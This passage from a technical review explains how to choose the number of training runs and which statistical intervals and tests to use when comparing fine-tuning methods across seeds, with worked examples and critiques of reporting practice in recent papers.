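Resampling the seeds can also make a ranking look certain by chance. Suppose the runs of two methods are paired by seed, and A beats B on all five seeds. A is then ahead in every possible resample, so the estimated chance of a reversal is zero. But if the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win on all five seeds one time in 16.

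Even without such accidents, the bootstrap underestimates the spread. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives the factor for a mean as $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, so the bootstrap standard error is about 11% too low with five runs and 18% too low with three. Singh therefore warns that the low reversal rates in the compression study describe the stability of the observed averages and don't show that five seeds are enough in general.

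Resampling seeds also leaves out variation from anything the runs shared, such as the checkpoint or the training examples. A ranking that holds in 99% of resamples could still reverse with another checkpoint.

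## How many runs to make, and which interval or test to use

Before training starts, an experimenter should decide the smallest difference that would matter to a user and use it to choose the number of runs. For example, a team might decide that a gain of less than 1 point from full fine-tuning wouldn't justify storing a full-size network for every task. The team then has no reason to do the extra runs needed to detect smaller gains.

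### From a difference to a number of runs

Let $d$ be the smallest difference that matters and $s$ the seed SD of each method. Each method then needs

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_1+z_2)\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

runs. The value $z_1$ sets the rate of false alarms and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value $z_2$ sets the power, which is the probability of detecting a true difference of size $d$. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. The gap between two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$, and the formula makes $d$ at least $z_1+z_2$ of these standard errors. If the methods have different SDs, $s_A^2+s_B^2$ replaces $2s^2$.

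Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the formula in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they trained language models to reason in Greek with LoRA. Three runs of one configuration, identical except for the seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4%, an SD of 4.4 points. To detect a difference of 6.3 points, one of the effects they had measured, with 90% power, they would need

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\times 4.4}{6.3}\right)^2 \approx 10.3$$

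or 11 runs per method. A difference of 3.2 points would take 40. They could afford neither, and the three runs led them to withdraw five conclusions that they had already written down.

This calculation uses observed effects, which is risky because effects that stand out in a few runs tend to be exaggerated. If the true effect is smaller than 6.3 points, 11 runs are too few. Basing $d$ on the size of difference a user would care about avoids this problem.

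The required number grows with the square of $s/d$, so it can differ enormously between test sets. For two methods that both varied as much as the fully fine-tuned prompt-safety encoder (seed SDs of 0.4 points in distribution and 3.0 on WildJailbreak), detecting a 1-point difference with 80% power would take 3 runs per method in distribution and 142 on WildJailbreak. (The 3 should really be 4, because the formula treats the SD as known. Adding one run roughly corrects for this.)

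*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a seed SD of about 5 points for reinforcement learning after pretraining. With that SD, detecting a 5-point gain at 80% power takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. According to the paper, only the spread between independent runs belongs in the sample-size formula. Variation between prompts or training steps within a run is a different quantity, so it can't be used to calculate the number of seeds.

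Someone with a fixed budget can turn the calculation around and ask how large a difference the runs could detect. With equal SDs and independent runs, 80% power requires a true difference of about this size:

| Runs per method | Detectable difference, in seed SDs |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 1.1 |

The two methods don't need the same number of runs. If their SDs are 2.0 and 0.4 and there are 12 runs in total, six runs of each give a standard error of 0.83 for the difference between their means, while nine runs of the noisier method and three of the other give 0.71.

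### Planning with an uncertain SD

An SD from three runs is a very rough estimate. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true SD is about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, or 2.3 to 27.7 points for the Greek models. The number of runs needed depends on the square of the SD, so the estimate of 11 runs could be anything from 3 to about 400. The scores also look more like two good runs and one failed run than like draws from a normal distribution. In the low run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

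A pilot experiment gives a better estimate, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests using about ten seeds for it. For a paired comparison, the guide recommends estimating the standard deviation of the differences directly, then using it with the smallest improvement of interest to choose the number of runs.

Even a reasonable pilot often leads to an experiment with too few runs. Knopov and Shvai tested this in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* with 1,000 small image networks that differed only in their seed. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs per method, calculated the number of runs needed for 80% power, and drew that many new runs. The experiments succeeded only 60 to 66% of the time, because two-thirds of the pilots had led to run counts that were too low. A sample variance falls below the true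 variance more often than above it, and 60% of the pilots included none of the worst 5% of seeds.

Their remedy is to plan with the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for the variance. When the variance is estimated from five runs per method, this multiplies the required number of runs by about 1.7. Planning this way brought the power close to its target, even though these scores were far from normally distributed.

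The simplest valid design leaves the pilot runs out of the final test. Adding runs until the result becomes significant is not valid, because each extra test increases the overall probability of a false positive.

### Intervals for independent and paired runs

When the runs of two methods are independent, Welch's interval for the difference in means is

$$\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B \;\pm\; t_\nu\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

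The multiplier $t_\nu$ comes from the $t$-distribution. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two terms under the square root, the degrees of freedom are

$$\nu = \frac{(u_A+u_B)^2}{\dfrac{u_A^2}{n_A-1}+\dfrac{u_B^2}{n_B-1}}$$

Suppose A leads by 3.0 points after five runs of each method, with SDs of 2.0 for A and 0.4 for the other method. The standard error is 0.91 and $\nu$ is 4.3, so the 95% interval is 3.0 ± 2.5. The older $t$-test, which assumes equal SDs, would use 8 degrees of freedom and give 3.0 ± 2.1, which is too narrow because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the five runs of A.

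If each run of A has a partner among the runs of B, such as a run on the same draw of training examples, the experimenter can subtract first and analyse the $n$ differences. The interval is their mean plus or minus $t_{n-1}\,s_D/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_D$ is their SD. As with shared checkpoints, the variance of the mean difference depends on the correlation $r$ between partners:

$$\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2-2r\,s_A s_B}{n}$$

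Pairing therefore reduces the variance only if $r$ is positive, and a negative correlation increases it.

Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom, since $n$ differences leave only $n-1$, while two independent groups with equal SDs have $2(n-1)$. With five pairs, the multiplier rises from 2.31 to 2.78, so pairing narrows the interval only if $r$ is above roughly 0.3. With three pairs, the threshold is about 0.5.

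Pairing runs by seed can make the interval much narrower when the correlation is high. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared tax policies learned with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of wealth inequality, the estimated effect was −0.039. The paired interval was −0.052 to −0.027, and the independent interval was −0.097 to 0.018. A likely reason for the high correlation is that the seed determined which of a few broad tax regimes the learner settled into, with or without the basic income.

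Fine-tuning methods may share much less randomness, because the same seed number might set LoRA's random factor in one run and a new output layer in the other, and those draws are unrelated. When Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model, the correlation between methods in scores on individual images was 0.878 for runs with the same seed number and 0.876 for runs with different ones. Shared training samples or checkpoints are a better reason to expect a useful correlation. The experimenter should choose between the two analyses based on the experiment's design, because picking whichever interval is narrower afterwards makes false alarms more common.

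### What three or five pairs can show

A sign-flip test compares paired runs without assuming normally distributed scores. If two methods are equally good and their partners are interchangeable, each difference was as likely to come out negative as positive. The test works like this:

1. List every way of assigning plus and minus signs to the $n$ observed differences. There are $2^n$.
2. Calculate the mean difference for each.
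3. Find the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean. This is the $p$-value.

Even if A wins on every pair, the observed assignment and its mirror image are both at least as extreme as the observed result, so the $p$-value can't be lower than $2/2^n$.

| Pairs | $t$ multiplier (95%) | Half-width of the interval, in SDs of the differences | Lowest possible sign-flip $p$ |
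| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 2.14 | 0.55 | 0.00006 |

A two-sided sign-flip test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level. A $t$-test can reach it with three, but only by assuming that the differences are normally distributed, and three values are too few to check that. The equivalent test for independent runs shuffles the method labels. With three runs of each method, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the lowest possible two-sided $p$-value is 0.1. With four runs of each, it is 0.03.

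The half-widths also explain why Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) saw their confidence intervals narrow quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. They chose ten seeds for *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, because of this pattern. Intervals based on the $t$-distribution narrow this way whatever the SD is, so the pattern doesn't show whether ten seeds are enough to detect a particular difference.

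Three runs can be enough for a very large one. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares four language model designs, pretrained with three seeds each. The new design's loss was 0.0153 lower than its closest competitor's, with a one-sided Welch $p$-value of 0.0017. The reported test statistic implies a seed SD of about 0.003, so the difference was more than five times the SD. (A one-sided test gives half the two-sided $p$-value when the result goes the expected way, so the direction has to be fixed beforehand.)

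### Showing that two methods are about equally good

A difference is often non-significant only because there were too few runs. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a rank test with five seeds found no significant difference between a new training method and its competitors in one noisy environment. With fifteen seeds, the new method beat every competitor ($p < 0.002$). Simulations based on the five original seeds suggest that, if the competitors' worst-case scores were 1.5 times the new method's, the test would detect the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

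A $p$-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the methods were equal. As Williams stresses, it isn't the probability that the methods are equal.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter fixes a margin $\delta$ in advance and starts from the hypothesis that the methods differ by at least $\delta$. At the 5% level, the data reject this hypothesis exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside $\pm\delta$. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided 5% tests, one for each end of the margin. With a margin of 1 point, some invented intervals would lead to these conclusions:

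| 90% interval for A minus B | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| 1.3 to 2.9 | A is better by more than the margin |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Equivalent, though A is probably slightly better |
| −0.6 to 0.5 | Equivalent |
| −0.8 to 2.4 | Undecided |

The tuned comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning by Alderete and colleagues, with an interval of −0.75 to 0.00, would pass at this margin too. If one method needs far fewer computing resources, a user may only need to know that it isn't worse by more than $\delta$. Then only the lower end of its interval matters.

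The number of runs for an equivalence test follows a similar formula. If the methods are exactly equal, 80% power at the 5% level requires

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(1.64+1.28)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Knopov and Shvai developed this approach after an experiment with two runs per method. The metric was the area under the ROC curve, here the probability that a model rates a random out-of-distribution image as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution one. On a scale of 0 to 100, the methods differed by 0.56 points, and the margin was 1 point. The 90% interval ran from −3.2 to 4.3, so the test was inconclusive.

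With an SD of 0.8 points, two runs per method would show equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were identical. Twelve runs per method would give 80% power in that case. If the true difference were the observed 0.56 points, the same power would take about 42 runs per method, because the interval would have to be narrow enough to fit between that difference and the margin.

Some tasks are too noisy for a narrow equivalence margin. Across the 25 BERT models from Sellam and colleagues, the SD on RTE was 6.1 points. Knopov and Shvai calculate that showing equivalence on RTE would take 636 runs per method for a 1-point margin and 27 for a 5-point margin. On SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, the SD was 0.5 points and five runs would be enough for a 1-point margin.

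Williams prefers a Bayesian version, which gives a probability for each conclusion. With a nearly uninformative prior, the true mean difference has a $t$-distribution centred on the observed mean, with scale $s_D/\sqrt{n}$ and $n-1$ degrees of freedom. If five paired differences have a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 1.0, there is an 82% probability that the true mean difference is within 1 point of zero, a 16% probability that A is better by more than a point, and a 1% probability that B is. If a conclusion requires a probability of 95%, the comparison is undecided.

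### Seeds and test items together

All the intervals above treat each run's average score as one observation. If the runs share a test set, the intervals apply only to those test items. An interval for performance on new items from the same source also has to account for test-set noise.

The two-way bootstrap does this by resampling runs and items together. Knopov and Shvai tested its 95% intervals in simulations. When seed variation dominated, the intervals contained the true difference only 84% of the time with two runs per method, and 73% when the runs' scores on individual items were very highly correlated. With five to eight runs, coverage was usually 94 to 95%. When item noise dominated, coverage was 98 to 100%, so the intervals were wider than necessary. The bootstrap is therefore reasonable only with about five or more runs per method.

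A mixed-effects model is the other common tool. For method $m$, run $r$ and test item $i$, the score is

$$y_{mri} = \mu + \alpha_m + b_i + c_{mr} + d_{mi} + \varepsilon_{mri}$$

The average advantage of a method is $\alpha_m$. The other terms are random: $b_i$ is the general difficulty of the item, $c_{mr}$ the luck of the run, $d_{mi}$ the extent to which the item suits the method, and $\varepsilon_{mri}$ whatever remains. With $n$ runs per method and $N$ shared items, the difference between two methods has

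$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{2\sigma_c^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma_d^2}{N}+\frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nN}$$

The difficulty $b_i$ cancels because both methods answer the same items. Suppose the SDs are 1 point for runs, 20 for $d$ and 25 for the remainder. Five runs and 2,000 items then give a standard error of 0.96. Quadrupling either the runs or the items reduces it to 0.73, and quadrupling both reduces it to 0.46. A fitted model can thus show whether to spend more on training or on labelling.

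Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, used such models to re-examine a fine-tuning method for summarising news articles. The method adds a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, that discourages the network from changing its pretrained features too much. They fitted one model in which both methods have the same mean and another in which the means differ, and tested whether the second fitted significantly better. The scores measure word overlap with a reference summary:

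| Comparison | Plain fine-tuning | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best run of each | 44.09 | 44.41 |
| Penalty averaged over 30 runs with different settings and seeds | 44.15 | 42.21 |

Both differences had $p$ below 0.0001, but they were in opposite directions. The averages include a poorly performing value of $\lambda$ that ordinary tuning would have ruled out, so the lower row shows the results to expect when settings are chosen without tuning.

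The tiny $p$-values are less convincing than they look. The statistical models had a random term for each article but none for each run, so they treated thousands of summaries from the same trained network as separate evidence about the method. Hagmann and colleagues call the effect of the seed negligible because it explained only 0.7% of the variance in individual scores, but that corresponds to an SD of about 1.1 points, more than three times the 0.32-point gain in the best runs. The seed affects a run's scores on every article, so its effect doesn't average out over a big test set as differences between articles largely do. A model for comparing methods therefore needs the run term $c_{mr}$, though with three runs it will estimate that term poorly, however many test items there are.

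### Several methods and test sets

Comparing every pair of five methods takes ten tests. If the methods are equally good and the tests are independent, ten tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.5% for each. With five paired runs, this raises the $t$ multiplier from 2.78 to 5.60 and doubles the width of every interval.

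Comparing the other methods only with a chosen reference, as Williams recommends, takes four tests for five methods, so less power is lost to the correction for multiple tests. Holm's procedure is also better than plain Bonferroni because it gives the same protection against false alarms and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It compares the smallest of $m$ $p$-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first $p$-value above its threshold.

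Williams also argues that Bayesian models with a region of practical equivalence make multiple comparisons less of a concern. This works best when one model covers all the methods and pulls extreme estimates toward the average. Separate analyses with uninformative priors don't make this adjustment, so the top method's estimated score stays inflated.

For claims across many datasets, Demšar recommended rank tests in 2006. The Friedman test ranks $k$ methods on each of $N$ datasets, averages each method's ranks to get $R_j$, and calculates

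$$\chi^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right)$$

If the $k$ methods are equally good, the Friedman statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. When the Friedman test is significant, the Nemenyi test compares pairs of methods. With five methods and five datasets, the average ranks of two methods must differ by at least 2.7 for the Nemenyi test to count the difference as significant, and the largest possible difference is 4. With twenty datasets, a difference of 1.4 is enough.

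Bouthillier and colleagues point out that these tests have little power on the three to five datasets in a typical machine learning paper. For two methods, Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which has the same minimum $p$-value as the sign-flip test. With five datasets, its two-sided $p$-value can't go below 0.0625, even if one method wins on all five. Ranks also ignore the size of a lead, so one method's lead of 0.1 points on one dataset can cancel the other's lead of 10 points on another.

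Rank tests count each dataset as independent evidence, even when the datasets are related. ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are all used to test networks fine-tuned on the same ImageNet images, and often the same networks. A method that suits ImageNet, or a lucky run, can therefore score best on all three. Five such test sets may provide little more evidence than a single training task. It is safer to report results on each test set separately, with a correction for the number of significance tests, and to use rank tests only for collections of datasets with separate training data.

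Williams describes an alternative, a hierarchical model that estimates a true difference for each task and assumes these differences come from a common distribution. Unlike a rank test, it uses the size and precision of each measured difference. It still needs tasks that resemble independent draws, and it also needs scores on comparable scales.

### Error rates of common decision rules

Bouthillier and colleagues used the variances from their own experiments to simulate three rules for deciding whether one algorithm is better than another. They gave each algorithm 50 runs, except under the rule that compares single runs.

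| Rule for declaring A better | False positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's single run beats B's by a threshold | About 10% | About 75% |
| A's average beats B's by a threshold | Under 5% | About 90% |
| A outperforms B often enough | About 5% | About 30% |

The last rule uses the probability of outperforming, $P(A>B)$, the chance that a run of A beats a run of B on the same data split. The estimate is the share of paired runs that A wins, and resampling the pairs gives a confidence interval. Under this rule, A is better if the interval's lower end is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. Bouthillier and colleagues call the first condition "significant" and the second "meaningful".

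Comparing averages did poorly mainly because the threshold was set at 2.0 SDs to match the typical published improvement. For normal scores with equal SDs, $P(A>B)=0.75$ corresponds to a true gap of 0.95 SDs, so the simulation counted many gaps between 0.95 and 2.0 SDs as meaningful even though the rule for averages was designed to reject them. A $t$-test on the same 50 runs adjusts its threshold to the noise and would miss far fewer, as Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge. The table is good evidence against using single runs or fixed thresholds, but it gives little reason to avoid comparing means with a proper interval.

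The criterion has other weaknesses for comparing adaptation methods. An upper end above 0.75 shows only that the data are compatible with a meaningful advantage. With few runs, the interval can also shrink to a single point. If A wins all five pairs, every resample gives $P(A>B)=1$, so A counts as better under the rule even though the sign-flip $p$-value is 0.0625. The criterion also measures the gap in SDs, so 0.1 points can count as meaningful for a very stable method, while a noisy one needs several points. A margin in accuracy points is usually closer to what a user cares about.

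### Nine tests on three runs

Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, tested for significance with only three seeds. Their method, DiVE, fine-tunes CLIP while encouraging its representations of different images and captions to all shift by the same amount. They compared it with three competitors using paired $t$-tests. This table gives the accuracies after fine-tuning on ImageNet, with the $p$-values in brackets:

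| Test | DiVE (%) | FLYP (%) | FLYP + replay (%) | SnD (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 82.5 | 82.2 (0.0055) | 82.1 (0.0088) | 82.4 (0.26) |
| Five shifted test sets, average | 63.2 | 59.5 (0.00045) | 61.4 (0.0015) | 60.7 (0.00044) |
| Ten other datasets, average | 63.7 | 49.5 (0.00012) | 58.1 (0.0010) | 54.4 (0.00005) |

The standard deviations across seeds were between 0.0 and 0.3 points. Suzuki and colleagues don't mention correcting for the nine tests they made. Seven of the eight significant results remain significant with a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0056, and all eight do with Holm's procedure.

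All the $p$-values depend on assuming normality, since a sign-flip test on three pairs can't go below 0.25. This hardly undermines the conclusion for the shifted test sets, where the smallest lead is 1.8 points. The $p$-value for that lead implies that the paired differences have an SD of about 0.12 points. The 95% interval is roughly 1.5 to 2.1 points, or 0.9 to 2.7 when widened for nine tests. Seed noise of the observed size can't explain the lead, though three pairs may be too few to reveal occasional failed runs.

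The gains of 0.3 to 0.4 points on ImageNet itself are much less secure. Suzuki and colleagues chose the strength of DiVE's constraint from five values using the ImageNet validation set, the same set on which they reported ImageNet accuracy. They tuned the learning rate for every method but kept SnD's constraint at the strength from an earlier paper. Any advantage this gave DiVE would appear in every run, so a small $p$-value can't rule it out. The tests also cover only one checkpoint and one training set, so they don't show that DiVE would win with a different checkpoint or training set.

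### When only one to three runs are affordable

With one run of each method, there is no estimate of seed noise, and the data support a claim only about the two trained models. McNemar's test is suitable for that. If $n_{01}$ items are wrong only under A and $n_{10}$ only under B, the statistic is

$$\frac{(|n_{01}-n_{10}|-1)^2}{n_{01}+n_{10}}$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. With 90 items wrong only under A and 120 only under B, it is 4.0, so model A is significantly better. Training both again could still reverse the order.

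An SD from earlier work can help if it comes from the same method, checkpoint and test set, with a similar training recipe. Suppose an earlier study with 15 seeds found an SD of 0.5 points for each of two methods. A lead of 4 points between single runs of the two is then unlikely to be seed noise, but a lead of 1 point could easily be. The write-up should say that the SD comes from earlier work.

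With two or three runs per method, it is best to report every score and the interval for the difference, even if the interval is very wide. Researchers can also report the smallest difference the experiment could have detected, which is about three standard deviations across seeds for three runs per method. If the interval includes both zero and differences large enough to matter, the result is inconclusive. Comparing two methods with six runs each is often more useful than comparing six methods with two runs each.

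Runs made for other purposes can sometimes serve as repeats. Kirouane and Petrocheilos couldn't make 11 runs of each configuration, but they had trained 15 models with varying data and training recipes. They grouped these by whether training included a second phase. The groups differed by 6.9 points, and shuffling the group labels gave a $p$-value of 0.0008. This design estimates the second phase's average effect over all the variants, so it works best if the other differences are balanced between the groups.

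They also found that some outcomes needed fewer runs. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the three seeds, but the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, and almost all of it was in Greek each time. For a user who cares about a stable measure like these, three runs may be enough to show a large change, even though they provide almost no information about accuracy.

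## What robustness benchmarks and papers report about uncertainty

Some benchmarks for distribution shift require several runs per method, and a major conference asks authors about error bars. Recent papers still range from reporting single scores with no account of noise to reporting standard deviations over five seeds, and they often use a ± sign without defining it.

### Benchmark rules and conference checklists

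Submissions to *WILDS* must average at least three runs with different seeds on most datasets. They need five runs on CivilComments, where models classify online comments as toxic or not, and ten on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset where OOD accuracy varies so much. On PovertyMap, where models estimate wealth from satellite images, the repeats are five folds that test on different countries. The number in brackets after each average is the standard deviation (SD) across repeats. Each PovertyMap fold changes the training and test data as well as the seed, so the SD there includes variation from the data, which the SDs on the other datasets do not.

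The creators of WILDS also ask for both ID and OOD performance. They published their code, exact commands and all the trained weights, so other researchers can rescore the same models and calculate whichever error measure they prefer. (DomainBed goes further in one respect, since its standard errors come from repeating the whole hyperparameter search.)

The *Submission guidelines* for MillionTrees, a newer benchmark for detecting trees in aerial images, similarly require at least three seeds, even for entries that use extra data or specialised methods. They also forbid using the test set for training or model selection.

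A comparison can be unfair even with enough seeds. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) studied two WILDS datasets soon after their release in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*. Minor changes to training hyperparameters improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on the satellite images from Functional Map of the World. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, validation performance was only weakly related to test performance. Error bars over seeds don't show either problem, so readers also need to know how the researchers tuned each method and on what data.

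NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. The 2025 version includes a question on whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors who answer yes should explain which sources of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show the SD or the standard error. Authors choose the source, so error bars from rescoring one trained model can satisfy the checklist without measuring seed noise. They may also answer no if they give a reason, and an example in the instructions is that error bars would take too much computation.

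An older survey, Bethard's *We Need to Talk About Random Seeds* (2022), examined 85 papers on language processing. According to Zhou and colleagues, more than half showed potential misuse of seeds, and 24 (28%) used a single fixed seed. The larger figure is easy to misread because Bethard also counts it as risky to compare methods using score distributions in which only the seed varies. That practice is reasonable if both methods have already had the same hyperparameter search. The 28% figure is therefore better evidence of how often researchers ignored seed noise altogether.

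### Five papers from 2026

The following papers concern quite different tasks:

- *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compares soft prompting, a form of prompt tuning, with LoRA for detecting objects in pictures after training on very few examples.
- Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, fine-tune a vision-language model to control a robot arm.
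- Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, try to make CLIP's confidence match its accuracy after prompt tuning.
- Li, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *GRPO-TTA*, adapt CLIP to each test image separately, without labels.
- Saxena and colleagues measure how distorted pictures affect models that are already trained.

| Paper | Number of runs | What the seed changed | Error measure | Error measure for OOD results | Significance test |
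| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* | One in the main tables, three on 9 of 20 datasets in an appendix | Training | SD, in the appendix | None for losses on other tasks | None |
| Dalal and colleagues | One in the main table, five for two of nine methods in an appendix | Training | SD, for those two methods | Yes, for those two methods | Significance claimed, no test named |
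| Sharifdeen and colleagues | Three, averaged | Not specified | Variance, for two of seven prompt-tuning methods | None | None |
| Li and colleagues | Not given | Not given | None | None | None |
| Saxena and colleagues | One, with all seeds fixed | Nothing | None in the main results | None in the main results | None |

This sample is small and not random, so it can't show how common each practice is. Some papers report more. Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave 90% intervals for most of their out-of-distribution results, and Suzuki and colleagues (2025) gave standard deviations across seeds and paired tests.

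### What repeated runs revealed

The soft-prompting paper states that its main results are single runs. Its detection scores range from 0 to 100, and it advises readers to treat differences below about 1 point on any one dataset as ties. Its repeated runs suggest that this margin is far too small. Over three seeds, soft prompting had a standard deviation above 4 points on four of the eight datasets where its scores were clearly above zero. On pictures of lacrosse players, the three runs scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2.

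The original seed also seems to have been lucky for soft prompting. Averaged over the eight datasets, the method scored 14.0 with that seed but only 9.8 and 10.2 with the two new ones. Its three-seed average is 11.3, compared with 12.3 for LoRA. The headline result, from single runs on all 20 datasets, is a tie at 14.2. The soft-prompting average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so these repeats don't show that LoRA is better, but the tie is much less certain than it looks. One possible reason for the drop is that the researchers developed their method using the original seed, and some design choices may have looked good partly by luck.

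The paper attributes the spread to different random starting points for the prompts, but these prompts all start from the encoding of a space character, so the seed can't have changed them. The order of the training examples is a more likely cause. Scoring noise is unlikely to explain the spread, because rescoring the same trained prompts with new generation seeds gave an average SD of only 0.17 points.

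Dalal and colleagues' main table gives one run of each of nine methods on shifted versions of robot tasks. For their most important comparison, they trained their own method and the one it builds on with five seeds each. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as lighting and camera position, the success rate was 90.5 ± 0.6% for their method and 85.3 ± 0.3% for the base method (± SD). If the runs are independent, the 95% Welch interval for the difference is about 4.5 to 5.9 points. The improvement on this benchmark is therefore well supported, even though the paper does not name a statistical test.

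The ranking against other methods is less certain. The closest competitor on LIBERO-Plus scored 86.3% in its only run. If its standard deviation across seeds is also below one point, noise is unlikely to explain the 4-point gap. The in-distribution results are harder to judge, because the new method leads the best competitor by at most 1.8 points and those scores have no error measure.

### Fixed seeds and averages over datasets

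Fixing all the seeds makes a result repeatable, but the result can still depend on which seeds were chosen. Saxena and colleagues used seed 42 for their datasets and a fixed seed for each image's distortion. They argue that, because the seeds were fixed, cases where a stronger distortion did less harm reflect true model behaviour and not sampling variance. But a different noise pattern or sample of questions could have changed which severity levels did more harm.

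For example, suppose the model gets 10% of the 532 questions in their harder set right at one severity level and wrong at the other, or the reverse. If the two levels are equally harmful on average, the difference in accuracy still has an SD of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{532}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. A repeat with the same seeds would reproduce the same difference exactly, so it would give no sign of this uncertainty.

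Averages can also hide large differences between datasets. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 0.65 points over CLIPTTA, an existing method, across ten datasets. Their method is 21.4 points behind on the satellite images of EuroSAT and an average of 3.1 points ahead on the other nine datasets. Someone who works with satellite images would probably disagree with someone who works with ordinary photographs about which method is better, and the 0.65-point average is a poor summary for both.

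One method makes 63 random crops of every test image, so its accuracy can vary between runs even though it has no separate training stage. Most of the scores for competing methods come from their original papers. Differences in software, prompts or data preparation may therefore contribute to the gaps, and repeating only the new method with more seeds would not reveal that.

### What the ± sign can mean

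Suppose three runs of one method score 80, 82 and 84%. The mean is 82.0 and the SD is 2.0. A table could present these runs in several ways:

| Printed result | Meaning of the second number |
| --- | --- |
| 82.0 ± 1.2 | Standard error |
| 82.0 ± 1.6 | SD, dividing by the number of runs |
| 82.0 ± 2.0 | SD, dividing by the number of runs minus one |
| 82.0 ± 2.3 | 95% interval, using the normal multiplier of 1.96 |
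| 82.0 ± 5.0 | 95% interval, using the $t$ multiplier of 4.30 |

The largest number is more than four times the smallest. For three runs, the last row gives the appropriate 95% interval. Using the normal multiplier instead gives an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

Sharifdeen and colleagues report variances, which would be 4.0 for the same three runs. Variances are easy to misjudge because they are in squared units. One of their variances for calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) is 8.82, an SD of 3.0 points. Another is 0.01, an SD of 0.1 points.

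Sharifdeen and colleagues interpret their variances as evidence that their method is more stable than other calibration methods. With the prompt-tuning method CoCoOp, however, the variance in accuracy averages 1.25 for their method and 1.05 for a competing penalty. Each variance comes from three seeds, so such differences are little evidence that either method is more stable. With another prompt-tuning method, their method reduced average calibration error from 3.19 to 2.82 on four shifted versions of ImageNet. They report no measure of uncertainty for that result, and the variances from other datasets and prompt-tuning methods can't replace one.

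### Why overlapping error bars are a poor test

Whether two methods' error bars overlap depends heavily on which kind of error bar a paper reports, yet readers often treat an overlap as a sign that there is no real difference. With three independent runs per method and an SD of 2.0 for both, a difference is significant at the 5% level in a $t$-test when the means are about 4.5 points apart. Standard-error bars stop overlapping at a gap of only 2.3 points, where the $p$-value is 0.23. The 95% $t$ intervals don't separate until the gap reaches 9.9 points, where the $p$-value is 0.004.

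SD bars have a different problem, because they don't shrink as the number of runs grows. With 15 runs of each method and the same SD, a 3-point gap would be highly significant ($p < 0.001$), but the ±2-point bars around the means would still overlap.

Checking whether error bars overlap also ignores the pairing between scores from the same training sample. Suppose method A scores 80, 82 and 84% on three training samples, and method B scores 79.1, 80.9 and 83.0% on the same samples. Both SDs are about 2 points and the means are 1 point apart, so the bars overlap heavily. But A is ahead by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 1.25 points for the mean difference. Readers can't calculate this interval from a table that gives only each method's mean and SD, without the individual scores.

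### A minimum reporting list

A comparison of adaptation methods should include at least the following for the ID test and for every OOD test:

- What varied between runs, such as the initial weights, data order, training sample or checkpoint, and what stayed fixed. In few-shot work, this includes whether the seed also picked the training examples.
- The number of runs of each method on each test set, including any method with fewer runs than the others.
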